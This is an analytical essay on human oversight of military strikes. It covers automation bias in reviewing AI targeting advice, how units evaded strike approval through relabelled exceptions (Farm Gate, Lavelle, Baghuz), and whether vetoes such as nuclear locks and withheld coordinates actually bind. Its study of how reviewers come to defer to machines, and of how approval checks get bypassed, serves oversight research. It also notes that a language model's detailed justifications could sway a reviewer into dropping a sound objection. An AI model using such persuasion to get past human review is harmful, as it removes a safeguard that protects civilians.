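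Both kinds of error have killed people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner because, according to Kahn and colleagues, its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice had favoured the automated settings.

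### The effect of time pressure

Harder rounds in the nine-country experiment made people about three or four percentage points more likely to switch. But in those rounds people could have both less time and a more obscured view of the aircraft, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of haste.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affects the use of AI advice in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although this may have been due to the way the experiment simulated the pressure. But it appeared to make the bias more severe, because people under pressure moved their answers further towards the advice and performed worse when the advice was wrong.

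The measure behind this finding is the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance a person moves from her own estimate towards the adviser's. If an officer expects a strike to kill 12 civilians and the software's estimate is two, a weight of 0.5 brings her estimate to seven and a weight of 0.9 brings it to three. Under the limit of five civilian deaths that Israeli officers described, she would refuse the strike in the first case and approve it in the second. A count of how often people defer would not show this difference, because she defers to the software in both cases.

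### Tests of remedies

Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer is not enough to stop them from deferring to it. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments decided first, and many still switched to the machine's answer. Deciding first may still help, but neither experiment could test this because neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

Having reviewers decide before they know the machine's recommendation is also harder in a headquarters. The drone participants saw the image before the robot spoke, but when software nominates a target, the reviewer knows what it concluded as soon as the file arrives. To get an independent judgement, someone would have to give her the photographs and intercepts without the conclusion, mixed with files on people or buildings that the software had not nominated.

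Related measures force people to think before they accept advice, such as by making them wait or ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying the method on life-or-death decisions, where people would have stronger reasons to think carefully but might have less time.

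Telling reviewers how thoroughly the adviser had been tested affected West Point cadets but made almost no difference to young civilians. Cadets switched on 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, and on 4.6 percent when its testing was described as unfinished. The civilians' rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the experimenters assigned the descriptions at random, regardless of whether the advice was right. The result shows that cadets pay attention to claims about testing, which is useful if the claims are true. If a supplier exaggerates, the cadets would be easier to mislead than the civilians. The experiment didn't test a display that shows how uncertain the software is about each target.

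More explanation doesn't always help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demand too much effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, but reviewers may be less likely to catch those that remain. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a system goes from 100 errors in every 1,000 recommendations to 20, but reviewers go from catching 70 percent of them to catching 10 percent, 18 errors get through instead of 30. This is still an improvement, but reviewers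 now catch only 2 errors instead of 70, so most of the benefit of human review is lost.

Taking the machine away for occasional checks may not restore a reviewer's independent judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. Someone who has never used the system would therefore be a better choice for a spot check than the officer who uses it every day.

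The drone and aircraft experiments did not test accountability or a second reviewer. Participants judged alone, and the West Point cadets earned their bonus points for finishing the survey, regardless of their accuracy. Accountability could make reviewers more careful, or it could encourage them to follow the machine so that they can blame it. Dobos and colleagues call the second possibility "moral buffering". To tell which effect is stronger, an experimenter could require some participants to defend their decisions afterwards and compare their accuracy with that of the other participants.

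A second reviewer would add little if both relied on the same misleading file. But if each independently accepts wrong advice 35 percent of the time, and either can stop the strike, both will accept it only about 12 percent of the time. Adding a second reviewer also means that more sound requests are refused. If each reviewer independently refuses 10 percent of them, together they will refuse 19 percent.

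### From a screen to a headquarters

The cadets resisted wrong advice much better than civilians did on the same task, so estimates from the general public may exaggerate how much trained reviewers defer to machines. But cadets are not experienced officers either. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar tests on noncommissioned officers and on officers later in their careers, whose training and experience differ from those of cadets.

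Other differences probably make people better reviewers in the experiments than they would be in war. Participants judged 10 or 12 cases in one sitting, and the cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, whereas an officer may review dozens of files a day for weeks. Half the advice in the drone and aircraft experiments was wrong. A military system that people have learned to trust may be wrong much less often, so a reviewer may go longer without seeing an error and stop checking.

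The advisers were also simple. The aircraft adviser gave only an identification, and the robots that talked with participants used scripted lines. Even so, participants deferred to the talking robots slightly more often (in about 68 percent of disagreements) than to a machine that showed its answer in a text box (65 percent). A current language model can answer questions and write a detailed justification for each target. This could help a reviewer find the weak point in a request, or it could persuade the reviewer to drop a sound objection.

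Command pressure is harder to allow for, because it can work in either direction. Unlike a volunteer at a screen, an officer whose superior is demanding targets has a reason to accept bad advice. An officer whose last mistake killed a family may refuse even good advice. A more realistic experiment could put serving officers in a long exercise, plant a few errors among hundreds of mostly sound recommendations, and have a commander press some of the officers for faster results. It could also let the commander overrule them, whereas in the drone and aircraft experiments the participant's final answer always stood.

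## Which actions need approval: exceptions, relabelling and parallel chains of command

The participants in those experiments saw every recommendation before anyone acted on it, but a military approver sees only the requests that someone is obliged to send her. A requester who can put an action into a category that needs less approval, or none, doesn't have to persuade her.

An approver can end up stopping far fewer bad requests even if she works as before. In an earlier example, an approver stopped 36 percent of them. If 80 percent of all actions now bypass her, and bad requests are equally common on both routes, she stops 7.2 percent of all bad requests (0.2 × 0.36). But people with doubtful requests have the most reason to bypass her, and if 95 percent of bad requests do so, she stops 1.8 percent (0.05 × 0.36). She couldn't detect the problem from her own files, and her approval rate might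 even rise.

### A Vietnamese airman on board

In November 1961 President Kennedy announced that the United States would help South Vietnam without committing combat forces. The Geneva Accords of 1954 prohibited bringing in more troops or combat aircraft, and the United States had pledged to support the accords, although it had not signed them. An American combat mission would therefore have needed a new decision in Washington, but a training flight did not need one.

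That December the US Air Force began the Farm Gate programme, in which American crews flew armed T-28 and RB-26 aircraft with South Vietnamese markings. According to Project CHECO, Admiral Felt's Pacific headquarters allowed Farm Gate to fly every kind of conventional combat mission, provided that a Vietnamese was on board to receive training. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added that Farm Gate could fly these missions only when the South Vietnamese air force could not, and that Vietnamese crews should take over as soon as possible.

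At first the rule had some connection with training. In March 1962 Felt proposed telling the public that American pilots flew with Vietnamese pilots and acted only as their instructors. But Vietnamese pilots stopped flying in Farm Gate aircraft that November, the same month the American command in Saigon issued a directive requiring mixed crews. Low-ranking airmen took the pilots' places. A Vietnamese sergeant scheduled them, and they waited on alert in a room next to the American squadron's operations room. These airmen were not pilots, so it is hard to see how they could have been learning to take over the mission.

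The rule did stop some flights. The American air headquarters in Saigon admitted in 1964 that it had "infrequent" cancellations and delays because no Vietnamese airman was available. The four pilots who defended the airfield at Soc Trang in 1963, however, took off without one. Nothing suggests that these airmen had any say over targets, so their presence was only a nominal check on the merits of a strike.

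Senior officials in Washington knew what the flights were. In February 1963 the State Department told the embassy in Saigon that Farm Gate was a "clear violation of the Geneva Accords". Ambassador Frederick Nolting told reporters that American pilots never operated alone and that the purpose was training, and the reporters said they were satisfied. The label made the missions harder to challenge for people outside the government that had limited them, including journalists and the international commission that supervised the accords.

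South Vietnamese officers had more control over American aircraft when they controlled the runway. During the coup of 1 November 1963, Colonel Ky, the new head of the air force, sent word through the joint operations centre that American aircraft could take off only for approved rescues or operational necessity. Until he lifted the order forty minutes later, his consent mattered in a way that the airman's presence never had.

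In September 1964 the Joint Chiefs asked to change the rules to match practice more closely. They wanted permission to fill the seat with Vietnamese observers, describe the mission as combat support as well as training, use American markings, and send all-American crews to urgent calls. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara accepted only the observers. He kept the appearance of a training programme and refused the exception that would have helped troops in an emergency. The cover lost its purpose in 1965, when the United States began to bomb openly.

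The word "defensive" caused a similar problem for American helicopter crews. The November 1962 directive let them return fire but not shoot first. The Joint Chiefs had already classed suppressive fire on escort missions as defensive, and in February 1963 they let crews shoot first at clearly identified Viet Cong who threatened the aircraft. This was sensible, since waiting to be shot at would endanger a helicopter full of soldiers. But it left each crew to judge who was a threat, and no approver could review that judgement before the shooting started.

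### Protective reaction over North Vietnam

The same idea of defence led to a much larger dispute in 1972. President Johnson had stopped the bombing of North Vietnam in 1968, and the United States understood that the North would not fire on unarmed reconnaissance aircraft in return. When North Vietnamese gunners did fire, American fighters began escorting the flights and attacking the defences in what the military called "protective reaction strikes".

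Clodfelter (2016), in *Violating Reality*, a National War College case study, describes the rule in force when General John Lavelle took over Seventh Air Force in July 1971. Escorts could strike any missile or anti-aircraft site south of 20 degrees north that fired at American aircraft or was "activated against" them. The second condition reflected a new warning device, which sounded a tone in a pilot's headset when a radar locked on to his aircraft. The pilot then had a few seconds to attack before the enemy fired. Escorts could attack only the air defences, even if they saw tanks or stockpiled supplies.

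By that autumn, North Vietnam was preparing to invade the South. It had 13 missile sites in southern North Vietnam and Laos, up from two the previous dry season, and its fighters had begun to threaten American B-52 bombers. Lavelle needed to strike the fighters' airfields. He later said that Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, advised him during a visit to Saigon to send a reconnaissance flight over the airfield at Quang Lang and attack if the defenders fired. Lavelle doubled the usual escort. On 7 and 8 November, American aircraft flew to Dong Hoi and Quang Lang, drew fire at both and attacked.

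Moorer told the Senate in 1972 that he had never suggested planning these strikes in advance. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, testified that it was a violation to plan an attack in which crews would bomb whether or not anyone fired at them. This distinction is much less clear in practice than on paper if the enemy always fires, because planning a response and planning an attack then produce the same mission.

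Moorer himself apparently thought the enemy always fired on reconnaissance aircraft. At a meeting on 2 February 1972, seven months before his testimony, he told President Nixon that he wanted heavy bombers to support reconnaissance aircraft near the airfields and to attack "if these aircraft are fired upon, which they always are". Clodfelter quotes this from the record of the meeting. This remark is the best evidence for Lavelle's account of what his superiors wanted, since Moorer made it before anyone had accused Lavelle and had no reason to shift blame.

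There were other signs of encouragement:

- Two weeks after the November raids, Admiral John McCain, the Pacific commander, told Moorer and Ryan that they complied with the existing authorities.
- Ryan complained about the poor bombing at Quang Lang. He visited the crews' base in Thailand in December and told them he was upset with the results. Their wing commander, Colonel Charles Gabriel, wrote that his men inferred that the strikes had clearance from at least as high as Ryan.
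- At a conference in Honolulu on 4 and 5 December, Moorer's representative told commanders to be more aggressive and flexible. He suggested raising the escort for a reconnaissance aircraft from two fighters to eight or even 16, and said that the Joint Chiefs would not question aiming points.

Lavelle's operations chief, General Alton Slay, thought the meaning of 16 escorts was obvious. "That's overkill to protect one little reconnaissance airplane," he said. Moorer said the extra fighters were for dealing with enemy aircraft. Those were a real danger, but in February he had told Nixon that a typical mission had one reconnaissance aircraft, two fighters for protection and eight attack aircraft.

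Ryan's complaint shows how a commander can widen an exception without rewriting it. If he criticises his crews' aim but not their planning, they will reasonably conclude that he objects only to the misses. Lavelle's superiors also had an advantage over him, because they could welcome a successful strike and still cite the written rule if the strike caused trouble.

The condition was also weak because the requester could bring it about. Lavelle could be almost certain of meeting it by sending a reconnaissance aircraft and bombers together over a defended airfield. The radar condition could become weaker still because North Vietnam learned to link its radars so that one could track an aircraft for another. If every radar in a network counts as activated when any of them is tracking an aircraft, almost any flight over the country permits a strike.

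Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist at the base in Thailand, ended the practice by writing to Senator Harold Hughes in early 1972 that pilots regularly reported ground fire that had never happened. The Air Force's inspector general agreed, and counted 28 unauthorised missions with 147 sorties (flights by single aircraft) over four months. Seventh Air Force flew between 25,000 and 40,000 sorties in that time. Ryan removed Lavelle, who retired, and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 to retire him at two stars instead of four.

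Recordings released in 2002 and 2003 showed that Nixon had authorised many of the strikes. In 2010 the Pentagon, with President Obama's support, asked the Senate to restore Lavelle's rank, but the committee refused. Clodfelter, who says openly that he wants to help clear Lavelle, argues that Lavelle neither broke the rules nor falsified reports. There is strong evidence that superiors encouraged aggressive strikes, but it doesn't excuse the false reports, whoever ordered them. A pilot who invents enemy fire denies his superiors a chance to see that the exception no longer fits what crews are doing.

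### Self-defence in Syria

The American campaign against the Islamic State had an emergency exception that let troops in immediate danger, or the local forces they supported, call in a strike without most of the usual review. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that officials in Iraq had described less stringent procedures for defending ground troops and for quickly repelling developing threats.

Task Force 9, a secret American special operations unit, ran ground operations in Syria. Its strike cell, Talon Anvil, had about 20 people and picked targets around the clock. According to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021), the task force was claiming self-defence for about 80 percent of the air strikes it called in by late 2018. Its own soldiers were usually well behind the front lines, but the self-defence rules also covered allied forces and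 allowed strikes on anyone who showed "hostile intent", even if they weren't shooting. In some cases this could include a car driving miles from any friendly troops.

In Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, the reporter Dave Philipps said that the Talon Anvil cell began to classify most of its strikes as self-defence because the officer who approved strikes too often told it to wait or refused. If he is right, the cell avoided the ordinary approval process because that process was substantive. Philipps also said that Talon Anvil launched something like 80 or 90 percent of American strikes in the campaign, which is a separate estimate from the share classed as self-defence.

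A share of 80 percent doesn't prove abuse. Syrian partner forces were on the offensive for much of the war, and when troops advance on an enemy who shoots back, many of the strikes that help them are defensive. To tell which strikes were, an inspector would need to know where the nearest friendly troops were at the time of each one and what threatened them. The stronger evidence comes from officials who dealt directly with the cell and told the newspaper that it claimed self-defence for targets far from the fighting. These officials are unnamed, but CIA officers also complained at the time, telling the Pentagon's inspector general about roughly ten strikes in which, they alleged, the task force knew that civilians would die. According to a former task force officer, the resulting secret report found all of the strikes legal.

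Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Pentagon, found that the casualty rate in Syria rose every year that Talon Anvil operated there and was about ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. These figures don't show how many deaths resulted from skipping review, because the fighting also moved into crowded towns, which may have caused some of the increase.

Other people could still object. Pilots refused to drop bombs when they thought the risk to civilians was unreasonable, and analysts in the United States argued with the Talon Anvil cell over a secure telephone. A pilot who refused could at least stop his own aircraft from striking, but the analysts had less power because the cell made the final decision. These objections also came late, after the cell had chosen the target and often when it wanted to strike within minutes.

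### The strike at Baghuz

On 18 March 2019, five days before the Islamic State lost its last territory in Syria, an American F-15 bombed a crowd beside a river at Baghuz. The task force logged the strike as self-defence. American officers in Qatar watched on high-definition drone video, and one of them typed that they had just bombed 50 women and children. About 70 people were killed, according to an early assessment.

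In *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*, reproduced by Just Security, US Central Command said as many as 200 fighters had counterattacked at about four in the morning. By its account, a partner position in danger of being overrun asked for help after ten o'clock. The partner force reported no civilians in the area, and the nearest American special operations troops said they could see none. The strike cell's drone had only a standard-definition camera, and Central Command said the cell didn't know that a better drone was overhead.

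The New York Times reported that the high-definition footage showed two or three armed men who didn't appear to be fighting. It also reported that Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in Qatar, flagged a possible war crime and warned that the unit seemed to be adding details to the strike log to justify the self-defence claim. The unit that had ordered the strike made the only immediate assessment of it and cleared itself.

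After the article appeared, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review, as Human Rights Watch (2022) recounts. General Michael Garrett led it, and his team reviewed 124 documents and 29 hours of video. Garrett concluded in U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) that the ground commander had acted reasonably on the information he had and had broken neither the rules of engagement nor the law of war. The commander had repeatedly received confirmation that there were no civilians in the strike area, but some of his information was inaccurate. Garrett criticised late reports at several levels of command but found no evidence that anyone had delayed them to hide the strike. He also judged the complaint to the inspector general unsubstantiated.

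The casualty figures changed several times. In 2021 Central Command said 80 people had died: 16 fighters, four civilians and about 60 whose status was uncertain. After Garrett's review, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*, the Pentagon gave a total of 73 casualties, with 56 dead (52 enemies and four civilians) and 17 wounded (two enemies and 15 civilians). The published summary of the review doesn't explain how investigators told fighters from civilians, so outsiders can't judge which count is more accurate.

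Even on Garrett's account, the exception removed a check that might have prevented the strike. The men asking for help were in danger and could not have waited for days of surveillance or a long legal review. But other people were already watching and could see the women and children, and the cell needed only to find out that those people were watching. The first investigation recommended using high-definition video for similar strikes and requiring coordination with any other coalition surveillance aircraft in the area, and Central Command adopted both measures. Just Security argues in its annotations that this amounts to admitting the precautions were feasible all along. That may go too far for 18 March, when the fighting was intense, but Central Command evidently thought crews could make such checks in later emergencies.

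### Separate American orders over Kosovo

Task Force 9 was partly a separate chain of command, since the air headquarters in Qatar did not know that the Baghuz strike was coming. In NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, planners deliberately separated the chains of command. Allied governments could review and object to targets on NATO's list, but the United States sent orders for some missions, chiefly those by stealth aircraft and cruise missiles, through a national channel.

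The French defence ministry complained afterwards that the United States had conducted part of the campaign outside NATO's framework and procedures. American officers defended the separate channel as a way to protect sensitive technology and prevent leaks that could endanger crews, but the Pentagon acknowledged in its report on the war that parallel command structures had complicated planning. The French and American accounts largely agree about what happened but differ over whether secrecy justified it. The arrangement lasted until the campaign ended in June 1999.

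The effect of an allied objection depends on what happened to the target afterwards. If France objected to a bridge and the United States then hit it with a cruise missile under national orders, the French review had controlled only the choice of weapon. If the Americans dropped such targets from both lists, the allies kept a veto even over missions they knew nothing about. Comparing the objections with the strikes that followed would show which happened. The United States also seems to have kept more secret than it needed to, because an ally can judge whether to bomb a bridge without knowing which aircraft will do it or what route it will fly.

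### What a working exception needs

Without exceptions to approval requirements, some of the people those exceptions protect would die. In late May 1964 General Joseph Moore, who commanded the American air headquarters in Saigon, asked for authority to use US aircraft for rescues in Laos. Project CHECO records that he had received no reply by 6 June, when communist forces shot down a Navy reconnaissance jet there. Its pilot, Lieutenant Charles Klussman, ejected safely. The ambassador received three requests to let American pilots cover the rescue helicopters. By the time permission arrived, ground fire had damaged both helicopters and Klussman was a prisoner.

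By the end of that year, the American rules included a narrow exception for rescues. Aircraft covering a rescue could attack people who fired on the helicopters, but they could enter the area around the downed crew only if the on-scene commander or rescue control asked them to. They also had to make sure their fire would not endanger friendly people on the ground. A pilot could apply these conditions quickly, but the request to enter the area had to come from someone else, whereas Lavelle could meet his condition himself by sending a reconnaissance flight over an airfield.

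Definitions often need correcting after people have used them. On 14 December 1964, American aircraft flew the first of a series of armed patrols over Laos and attacked a bridge and some buildings beside it. They were allowed to attack "targets of opportunity", meaning targets they came across on the way. Four days later William Sullivan, the ambassador to Laos, protested that the bridge didn't qualify unless enemy forces were moving on it, and that photographs showed destroyed houses that might have been civilian. The next day, the Pacific command agreed with him about the bridge. It limited such targets to unmistakable military activity that was mobile or temporary, and allowed attacks on fixed sites only if they were alongside an identified convoy or troops, or if the briefing had listed them as secondary targets.

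That correction took five days. It worked because Sullivan saw the photographs, had no part in flying the mission and had enough standing to make the military answer him. Navy aircraft still bombed a Laotian village by mistake later, at night, when crews had trouble seeing the ground, and the commander of the Laotian air force demanded even tighter limits. But the people responsible for the exception were learning how crews used it. At Baghuz, more than three years passed between the strike and Garrett's published findings.

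Review after the fact needs a deadline because delay lets a bad reading of the rules spread to other strikes. In the Department of Defense's *Timely and Thorough Assessments of Reported Civilian Harm Incidents* (2022), Austin also warned that delay could make people doubt the military's commitment to protecting civilians. The 1964 rules for defending Laotian airspace let the American air commander send fighters into Laos on his own authority, but required him to report any action to the Joint Chiefs by urgent message.

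A reviewer also needs evidence the requester can't alter afterwards. For a self-defence strike, the log could record, before the bomb drops, which friendly unit is in danger, where it is and what threatens it. This adds one line to a radio call the troops are already making. If the log lists a unit as in danger when it was ten miles from the threat, the reviewer can discover this from the unit's own records. The reviewer should come from outside the unit that struck. At Baghuz and at Lavelle's base in Thailand, the first objections came from people who had seen the evidence and had not ordered the strike. Garrett, however, did not think the existing system had an inherent conflict of interest.

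A published count would show how often the military uses the self-defence exception. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* covers mainly operations that the military has assessed as causing civilian casualties. Baghuz did not appear in the reports to Congress because nobody completed the steps to close the case. Even a complete casualty report would omit self-defence strikes that hit an empty field or killed only fighters. If the Pentagon had published each quarter the share of strikes classed as self-defence, a legislator could have asked in 2018 why it had reached 80 percent, instead of learning about it from a newspaper three years later.

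The count becomes more useful if someone reads a random sample of the cases behind it. Suppose a force reports 800 self-defence strikes in a year, and an inspector checks 50 and finds ten with no friendly troops in danger. The best estimate for the whole year is 160 such strikes, with a plausible range of about 90 to 260, which is precise enough to justify a wider inquiry. But the sample has to come from strikes reported under the exception, not from all missions. The sorties that ended Lavelle's career were about half a percent of those his command flew, so a random sample of 100 from the full record would probably have contained none of them.

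## Whether a refusal stops the action: nuclear locks, missile coordinates and paymasters

A requester who asks for consent, as the rules require, may still go ahead after a refusal. This is fairly rare within one army, because an officer who defies headquarters can lose his command. An ally's officers face no such penalty, so whether they respect a refusal may depend on little more than goodwill.

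If the approver controls something the action requires, such as a code, a helicopter or a set of coordinates, a refusal stops the action even if the people refused would disobey. The coalition could not forbid the Iraqi offensive at Tikrit, but it could withhold American aircraft, which Iraq had no authority to command.

Many inputs are useful without being indispensable. Suppose a rocket has a 90 percent chance of hitting with an ally's coordinates and a 40 percent chance with the unit's own. The unit has few rockets, and saving one for later is worth 0.5. Without the ally's help, firing at an ordinary target worth 1 brings an expected 0.4, so the unit holds its fire. A target worth 2 brings 0.8, so it fires anyway. The refusal stops the strike only if

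*hv* < *c*,

where *h* is the chance of success without the ally's input, *v* is the value of the target and *c* is the value of saving the rocket.

An approver in this position can block strikes on ordinary targets but not on the ones the unit wants most, and those may be the strikes she most wants to stop. Her veto also weakens as the unit's own coordinates improve. Once they are good enough for a 60 percent chance of a hit, the unit will fire at ordinary targets without her approval too.

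She can still threaten to withhold something the strike doesn't need, such as next month's ammunition. That gives the requester a reason to comply, but a requester who is willing to accept the loss can go ahead.

### American custody of NATO's bombs

Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe for its allies' aircraft and missiles. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody, so an allied pilot could not lawfully use one until the president released it. But some allied aircraft stood on alert with the bombs already attached, and custody could then mean only that an American guard stood nearby.

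Late that year, Representative Chet Holifield led a group from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on a tour of NATO bases. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) that Agnew found fighters carrying atomic bombs, guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if someone jumped into one of the planes and tried to take off, but nobody had ever given the soldier instructions for that.

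The group concluded that American control was inadequate, and Holifield reported this to President Kennedy early in 1961. No allied pilot is known to have tried to take a bomb. But nothing in the bomb itself required American consent, so an American refusal would work only if the pilot obeyed it or the soldier's shot hit its target.

Agnew and engineers at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, promoted a remedy that became known as the permissive action link, a coded lock built into the weapon. The lock prevents arming, and therefore a nuclear explosion, until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO. They gave the president a physical way to enforce his legal right to withhold consent, because an ally who seized a bomb would still lack the code.

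The strength of the lock depends on how many guesses it allows. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and someone trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later locks disabled the weapon after a limited number of wrong entries. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, a guesser's chance is one in 100,000. An ally who held a bomb long enough might still take it apart and rebuild it, so the lock mainly gave the United States time to recover the bomb.

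The allies had a physical veto too, because they supplied the pilots and aircraft. The Thor missiles stationed in Britain until 1963 had a literal dual-key system. A British officer's key launched the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its key.

Locks also involve a trade-off, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma. Commanders want a nuclear weapon always to work when the president orders its use and never to work otherwise. A lock helps with the second aim, but it stops an authorised crew if the code doesn't arrive. In a nuclear war, the headquarters that sends the code might be among the first targets. Distributing the codes early reduces this risk, but it lets local officers unlock the weapons without headquarters.

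Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles, long-range weapons based in the United States, to eight zeros and left it that way until 1977. The Air Force denied in 2014 that it had ever used such a code. The dispute does not concern the bombs on allied aircraft. If Blair is right, the missiles had locks, but every launch crew knew how to open them, so the president's refusal still depended on the crews' obedience.

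### Coordinates for Ukraine's rockets

HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher for guided rockets that the United States began sending to Ukraine in 2022, came with a less formal kind of control. The Washington Post reported in February 2023 that the United States and its allies provided or confirmed the coordinates for the vast majority of strikes by HIMARS and the similar M270 launcher. Three senior Ukrainian officials and a senior American official confirmed that Ukraine relied on this help, according to the Kyiv Independent's 2023 article on the Post report.

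According to Ukrinform's *Before Ukraine fires HIMARS, Pentagon confirms targets*, Ukrainian troops chose a target and reported it to senior commanders, who passed it to Americans at a base in Europe to verify the coordinates. The Ukrainians did not fire unless the Americans returned confirmed coordinates.

The Pentagon denied that this amounted to approval. "The U.S. does not approve targets," said its spokesman, General Patrick Ryder. He said that Ukrainians found the targets, prioritized them and decided which to attack.

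Ryder's statement and the officials' account can both be true. Ukraine had the formal authority, but the United States could refuse in practice by not replying. If the Americans confirmed every set of coordinates they could, they were only checking accuracy, but if they sometimes stayed silent because they disliked a target, they were also deciding whether to approve it. The officials described what happened when coordinates didn't come back, but not why they didn't.

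Ukrainian forces also relied on American coordinates partly by choice. They "almost never" fired without them, which suggests that they could. The American official said the arrangement ensured accuracy and saved scarce ammunition, and the Ukrainians usually chose their own targets for weapons from other countries. A missing reply therefore mainly made firing a poor use of a rocket, as the 40 percent chance did in the earlier example, rather than preventing the launch as a missing code would.

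In March 2025, after President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in the Oval Office on 28 February, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and much of its intelligence sharing. Krasnolutska, Timu and Drozdiak, in *U.S. freezes some intelligence for Ukraine as pressure mounts*, quote an American official as saying that the halt covered everything except what Ukraine needed to protect its forces. A senior Ukrainian official denied that intelligence had stopped.

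According to Liberal.gr, citing the *Washington Post*, at least one Ukrainian HIMARS team had gone a month without receiving coordinates for targets more than 40 miles behind the front line. Such coordinates had previously helped Ukraine disable Russian air defences and force supply hubs to move hundreds of kilometres back. If the team's account is right, the refusal affected Ukrainian gunners weeks before anyone in Washington announced it.

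Officials disagreed about how much the loss mattered. Valeriy Kondratiuk, a former head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said it mostly concerned imagery and wasn't critical, because European companies had their own satellites. An eastern European official thought allies would struggle to make up for it. They may have been thinking of different losses, since buying a photograph of a depot is easier than replacing a staff that checks coordinates every day.

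The Daily Mail also reported that Washington had told Britain to stop passing American intelligence to Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *US intelligence sharing freeze deprives Ukraine of Russian strikes warning, NYT reports* (2025). Britain is not much of a substitute supplier for intelligence it gets from the United States.

Nobody suggested that Ukraine had picked bad targets. Morgan Ortagus, a deputy American envoy, described the pause as a message to Zelensky to come to negotiations ready to make peace. The pause shows that the United States could stop some strikes, but not how carefully Americans reviewed individual ones.

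### The Pentagon's review of strikes into Russia

Later in 2025 the United States gained something much closer to an explicit right of approval. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy, designed a "review mechanism" for Ukrainian requests to fire long-range weapons into Russia, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had the final say. The Wall Street Journal revealed the mechanism that August in a story that Hindustan Times carried as *Pentagon Has Quietly Blocked Ukraine’s Long-Range Missile Strikes on Russia*.

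The review covered ATACMS, an American ballistic missile with a range of nearly 190 miles. It also covered European weapons that relied on American intelligence or components, such as Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile. American officials said the review had prevented Ukraine from firing any ATACMS into Russia since late spring. Two of them said Ukraine had asked at least once to hit a target and been refused.

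That request is stronger evidence than anything known about HIMARS. Ukraine had the missiles and wanted to use one, but did not fire after the refusal. However, the White House was trying to draw Russia into peace talks at the time, so the refusal may have reflected a policy against such strikes on any target.

A single known refusal doesn't explain months without a strike either. Ukraine may have stopped asking once it knew the answer, or it may have been saving its missiles. It had last received ATACMS in the spring, according to Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles*. Firing one without permission would have annoyed Washington, the only supplier that could replace it.

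Britain supplied the Storm Shadow missile and Ukraine supplied the aircraft, but the missile relied on American targeting data, so using it required American consent as well as theirs.

By October 2025 the authority to approve such attacks had moved from Hegseth to General Alexus Grynkewich, the top American general in Europe and commander of NATO's forces there. Ukraine then hit a Russian explosives and rocket-fuel plant in Bryansk with a Storm Shadow missile. Two American officials told the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in To Vima, that nobody had approved any such attack until the authority returned to European Command.

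The Bryansk strike may have been approved because a general was more willing than a politician to say yes, or because American policy had changed at about the same time. Trump was pressuring the Kremlin and considering whether to send Tomahawk missiles, which can fly more than 1,000 miles. Washington had also decided to provide intelligence for long-range strikes on Russian energy infrastructure, as TRT World's *US to provide Ukraine with intelligence for long-range strikes in Russia* reports. Hegseth might therefore have approved the strike in October too. To separate the two explanations, we'd need to compare similar requests that reached each man while the policy stayed the same.

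A NATO spokesman, Colonel Martin O'Donnell, said that Ukraine could strike deep inside Russia by itself and "does not need our permission". That was true of Ukraine's own drones and missiles, but not of the Storm Shadow missiles its allies supplied. Senator Angus King wanted the United States to have some control over the targets of any Tomahawks Ukraine received, to ensure that they hit only military sites.

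### Refineries and satellite terminals in 2026

A year later, Washington wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, the kind of target Washington had agreed in 2025 to help Ukraine attack. Trump blamed the strikes for high fuel prices, although experts attributed them mainly to the war with Iran. UNN's *The United States threatened to leave Ukraine without intelligence* (2026) cites an Axios report in which an American official said Kyiv had ignored about six requests to stop.

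Ukraine could ignore them because it was attacking with its own drones. In March 2026 alone, it launched about 7,000 long-range drones at Russian targets, according to *Ukraine's Long-Range Strike Command* (Ryan, 2026). American intelligence may have made these attacks more effective, but Ukraine did not need American missiles or launch codes to carry them out.

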